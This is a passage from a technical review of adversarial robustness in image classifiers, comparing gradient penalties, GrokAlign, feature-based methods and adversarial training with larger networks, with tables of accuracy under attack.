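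Researchers had tried gradient penalties for years with poor results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference in results to the activation function. They replaced the ReLU units in a pretrained ResNet-50 with smooth ones and trained each version the same way.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
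|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU (a form of Swish) | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

With ReLU, clean accuracy also collapsed, so the network failed to learn the task under the penalty. In a ReLU network, gradient descent on the penalty can account for changes to the slope inside the current region, but not for the jump when a weight update moves a region boundary across the image. A smooth unit makes that change gradual, so gradient descent can account for it. Region boundaries therefore matter here because they interfere with a method of lowering the slope. A weaker penalty can work despite them, since the networks of Srinivas and colleagues used softplus units that were almost identical to ReLU.

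Walker and colleagues also penalise the slope, but for all the class scores together. Their method, GrokAlign, adds the size of the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of every score with respect to every pixel, to the training loss:

ℓ(x) + λ · ‖J(x)‖

They prove that if the constant term of the linear function is zero at the training images and the size of J stays below a fixed limit, the network with the lowest loss has a J whose rows are all multiples of the image x.

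This direction is favourable because it maximises the distance to the decision boundary. With no constant term, the gap between two scores is w·x, where w is the difference between their rows of J, and the distance to the boundary is w·x/‖w‖. This ratio is largest when w points along x. It then equals the length of x, so an attacker would have to erase the whole image. The formula holds only within the linear region around x, whose edge is in practice much closer than the calculated boundary, so this result cannot guarantee robustness at the usual perturbation limits.

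Walker and colleagues ran a small test on CIFAR-10, training a convolutional network on 1,024 images and attacking it with AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual limit. GrokAlign improved robust accuracy, though they present this result only as a curve. The comparison network, trained with weight decay alone, became less robust over 36,000 training steps.

That decline suggests that long training isn't enough by itself to make networks robust, despite the earlier claim that it does so by moving region boundaries. Humayun, one of the researchers behind that claim, also worked on GrokAlign, where networks trained without the penalty showed no delayed robustness under the stronger attack. The experiment does not repeat the earlier one, though, because it used a tiny training set and squared-error loss.

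### Changing the features

Ilyas and colleagues tested the feature account most directly by removing fragile patterns from the training data, which helped mainly against small perturbations. Later methods try to influence which patterns the network learns to use during training.

One such method came from work on gradient penalties. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noticed that the gradients of robust networks are largest along the edges of objects, while those of ordinary networks are larger in flat areas. They trained Swin-B with a penalty on the angle between the gradient of a class score and the image's edge map, which does not directly restrict the size of the gradient. The network reached 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

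This result is good evidence that what a network responds to affects its robustness. It is also nearly two-thirds of what adversarial training achieved with the same architecture. But making a network respond to edges might also make it less steep, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report this network's gradient length. Training with both penalties while holding the slope fixed would separate the two effects.

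Other feature-level work modifies adversarial training. Wei and colleagues, who had found that robust networks share features such as wheels between cars and trucks, use this to explain the benefit of soft labels. With an ordinary label, a wheel that raises the "truck" score on a picture of a car increases the loss, so late in training the network stops using it. Soft labels from a teacher network allow some probability for "truck", and the loss becomes

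(1 − λ) · cross-entropy + λ · (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

with both terms computed on attacked images. Wei and colleagues cite a gain in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 for this kind of training. The method came before the explanation, though, and soft labels might help simply by reducing overfitting.

Their measurements also pose a difficulty for the superposition account. Robust accuracy peaked when classes shared features most, meaning that each last-layer feature contributed to different classes' scores on attacked images to similar degrees. Sharing a useful feature differs from interference, but a penalty on all overlap between classes would discourage both and could make a network less robust.

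No one seems to have tried such a penalty on a real image classifier. The closest substitute, widening a bottleneck, barely raised accuracy under PGD attacks.

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with ordinary training and switch to adversarial training later. They reasoned that ordinary training quickly builds useful features, which adversarial training can then make robust. They report equal or better robustness and higher clean accuracy, with 8% to 25% less training compute.

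The feature account could just as easily have predicted that starting with ordinary training would do harm, since it teaches a network the fragile patterns that adversarial training must then suppress. The two-layer model of fragile features suggests why this order may do little harm, because in that model a network also learns the fragile patterns during adversarial training before suppressing them. The boundary-distance account gives a simpler reason, because ordinary training is adversarial training with ε = 0, and Ding and colleagues had already recommended starting with a small ε. However, Wang and colleagues found that gradually strengthening the attack often improved clean accuracy without consistently improving robustness, so the benefit may be mostly faster training.

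### What the most robust networks have in common

The leading CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's collection all used adversarial training. Much of their improvement over the network from Mądry's group came from their larger size and extra training images, many of them made by image generators.

Size helps only in combination with robust training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared publicly available ImageNet networks at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Gradient size is the average sum of the absolute gradients of the loss.

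| Network | Ordinary: AutoAttack | Ordinary: gradient size | Adversarial: AutoAttack | Adversarial: gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 3,013 | 34.96% | 57 |
| Swin-B | 0% | 3,892 | 56.16% | 37 |
| Swin-L | 0% | 2,408 | 59.56% | 34 |

The larger transformer scored 3.4 points higher than the smaller one under adversarial training, but no higher under ordinary training. If a shortage of dimensions were the main cause of fragility, the extra capacity should have helped in both cases, unless the larger network used it to store more overlapping features. Adversarial training reduced the slope by a factor of 50 to 100 in all three architectures, consistent with the gradient-penalty results.

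None of the accounts predicted how much robustness would improve with larger networks and more data. The geometric accounts describe what a robust function looks like, but not how many parameters or images a network needs to learn one. The feature account fits the gains better, because if robust patterns are harder to learn than fragile ones, a network should need more examples and more capacity to rely on them. But the ordinary theory of overfitting also predicts that more data will help.

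Adversarial training does not depend on any of these explanations. Mądry and colleagues directly minimised the loss under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues derived an early, one-step version from the idea that networks are too linear, but networks trained this way failed against PGD at the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation limit.

In the table below, "beforehand" means that the account came first and led researchers to expect an improvement.

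| Intervention | Account behind it | Predicted beforehand? | Result | Does a rival account predict the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push region and decision boundaries away | Region boundaries and boundary distance | Yes | CIFAR-10, 2/255: 42.5% under attack, 39.0% guaranteed | Partly: the boundary term alone should help |
| Increase boundary distance for each image | Boundary distance | Yes, including the failure of large training limits | CIFAR-10, 8/255: 47.18% under PGD, 41.44% under AutoAttack | Yes: any account that explains why the boundary is close |
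| Penalise changes in the gradient | Low curvature | No: copied from adversarially trained networks | CIFAR-10, 8/255: 41.4% under PGD, 38.50% under AutoAttack | Yes: low slope |
| Penalise departures from linearity | Long linear regime | No: copied from adversarially trained networks | CIFAR-10, 8/255: 52.81% under a strong attack, 52.84% under AutoAttack | Yes: low slope |
| Penalise the gradient on natural images | Low slope | Yes, but early attempts did poorly | ImageNet, 4/255: 51.58% under AutoAttack | Yes: boundary distance and fragile patterns |
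| Penalise the Jacobian (GrokAlign) | Low slope in a favourable direction | Yes | CIFAR-10, 4/255: improvement under AutoAttack in a small test | Yes: boundary distance |
| Remove fragile patterns from the data | Fragile patterns | Yes | CIFAR-10: 21.85% under PGD at L2 0.5, 2.0% at 8/255 | Not clearly |
| Align gradients with image edges | Fragile patterns | Partly: copied from robust networks | ImageNet, 4/255: 35.02% under AutoAttack | Possibly: low slope |
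| Soft labels in adversarial training | Features shared by classes | No | CIFAR-10: from 41% to 48% robust accuracy | Yes: less overfitting |
| Ordinary training before adversarial training | Useful features first | Yes | Similar or better robustness at 8–25% lower cost | Yes: boundary distance |
| Widen a bottleneck | Superposition | Yes | CIFAR-10, 2/255: from 11.5% to 13.8% under PGD | Yes: greater capacity |
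| Adversarial training with larger networks and more data | None needed | No | CIFAR-10, 8/255: up to 75.28% under AutoAttack | All accounts can accommodate it afterwards |
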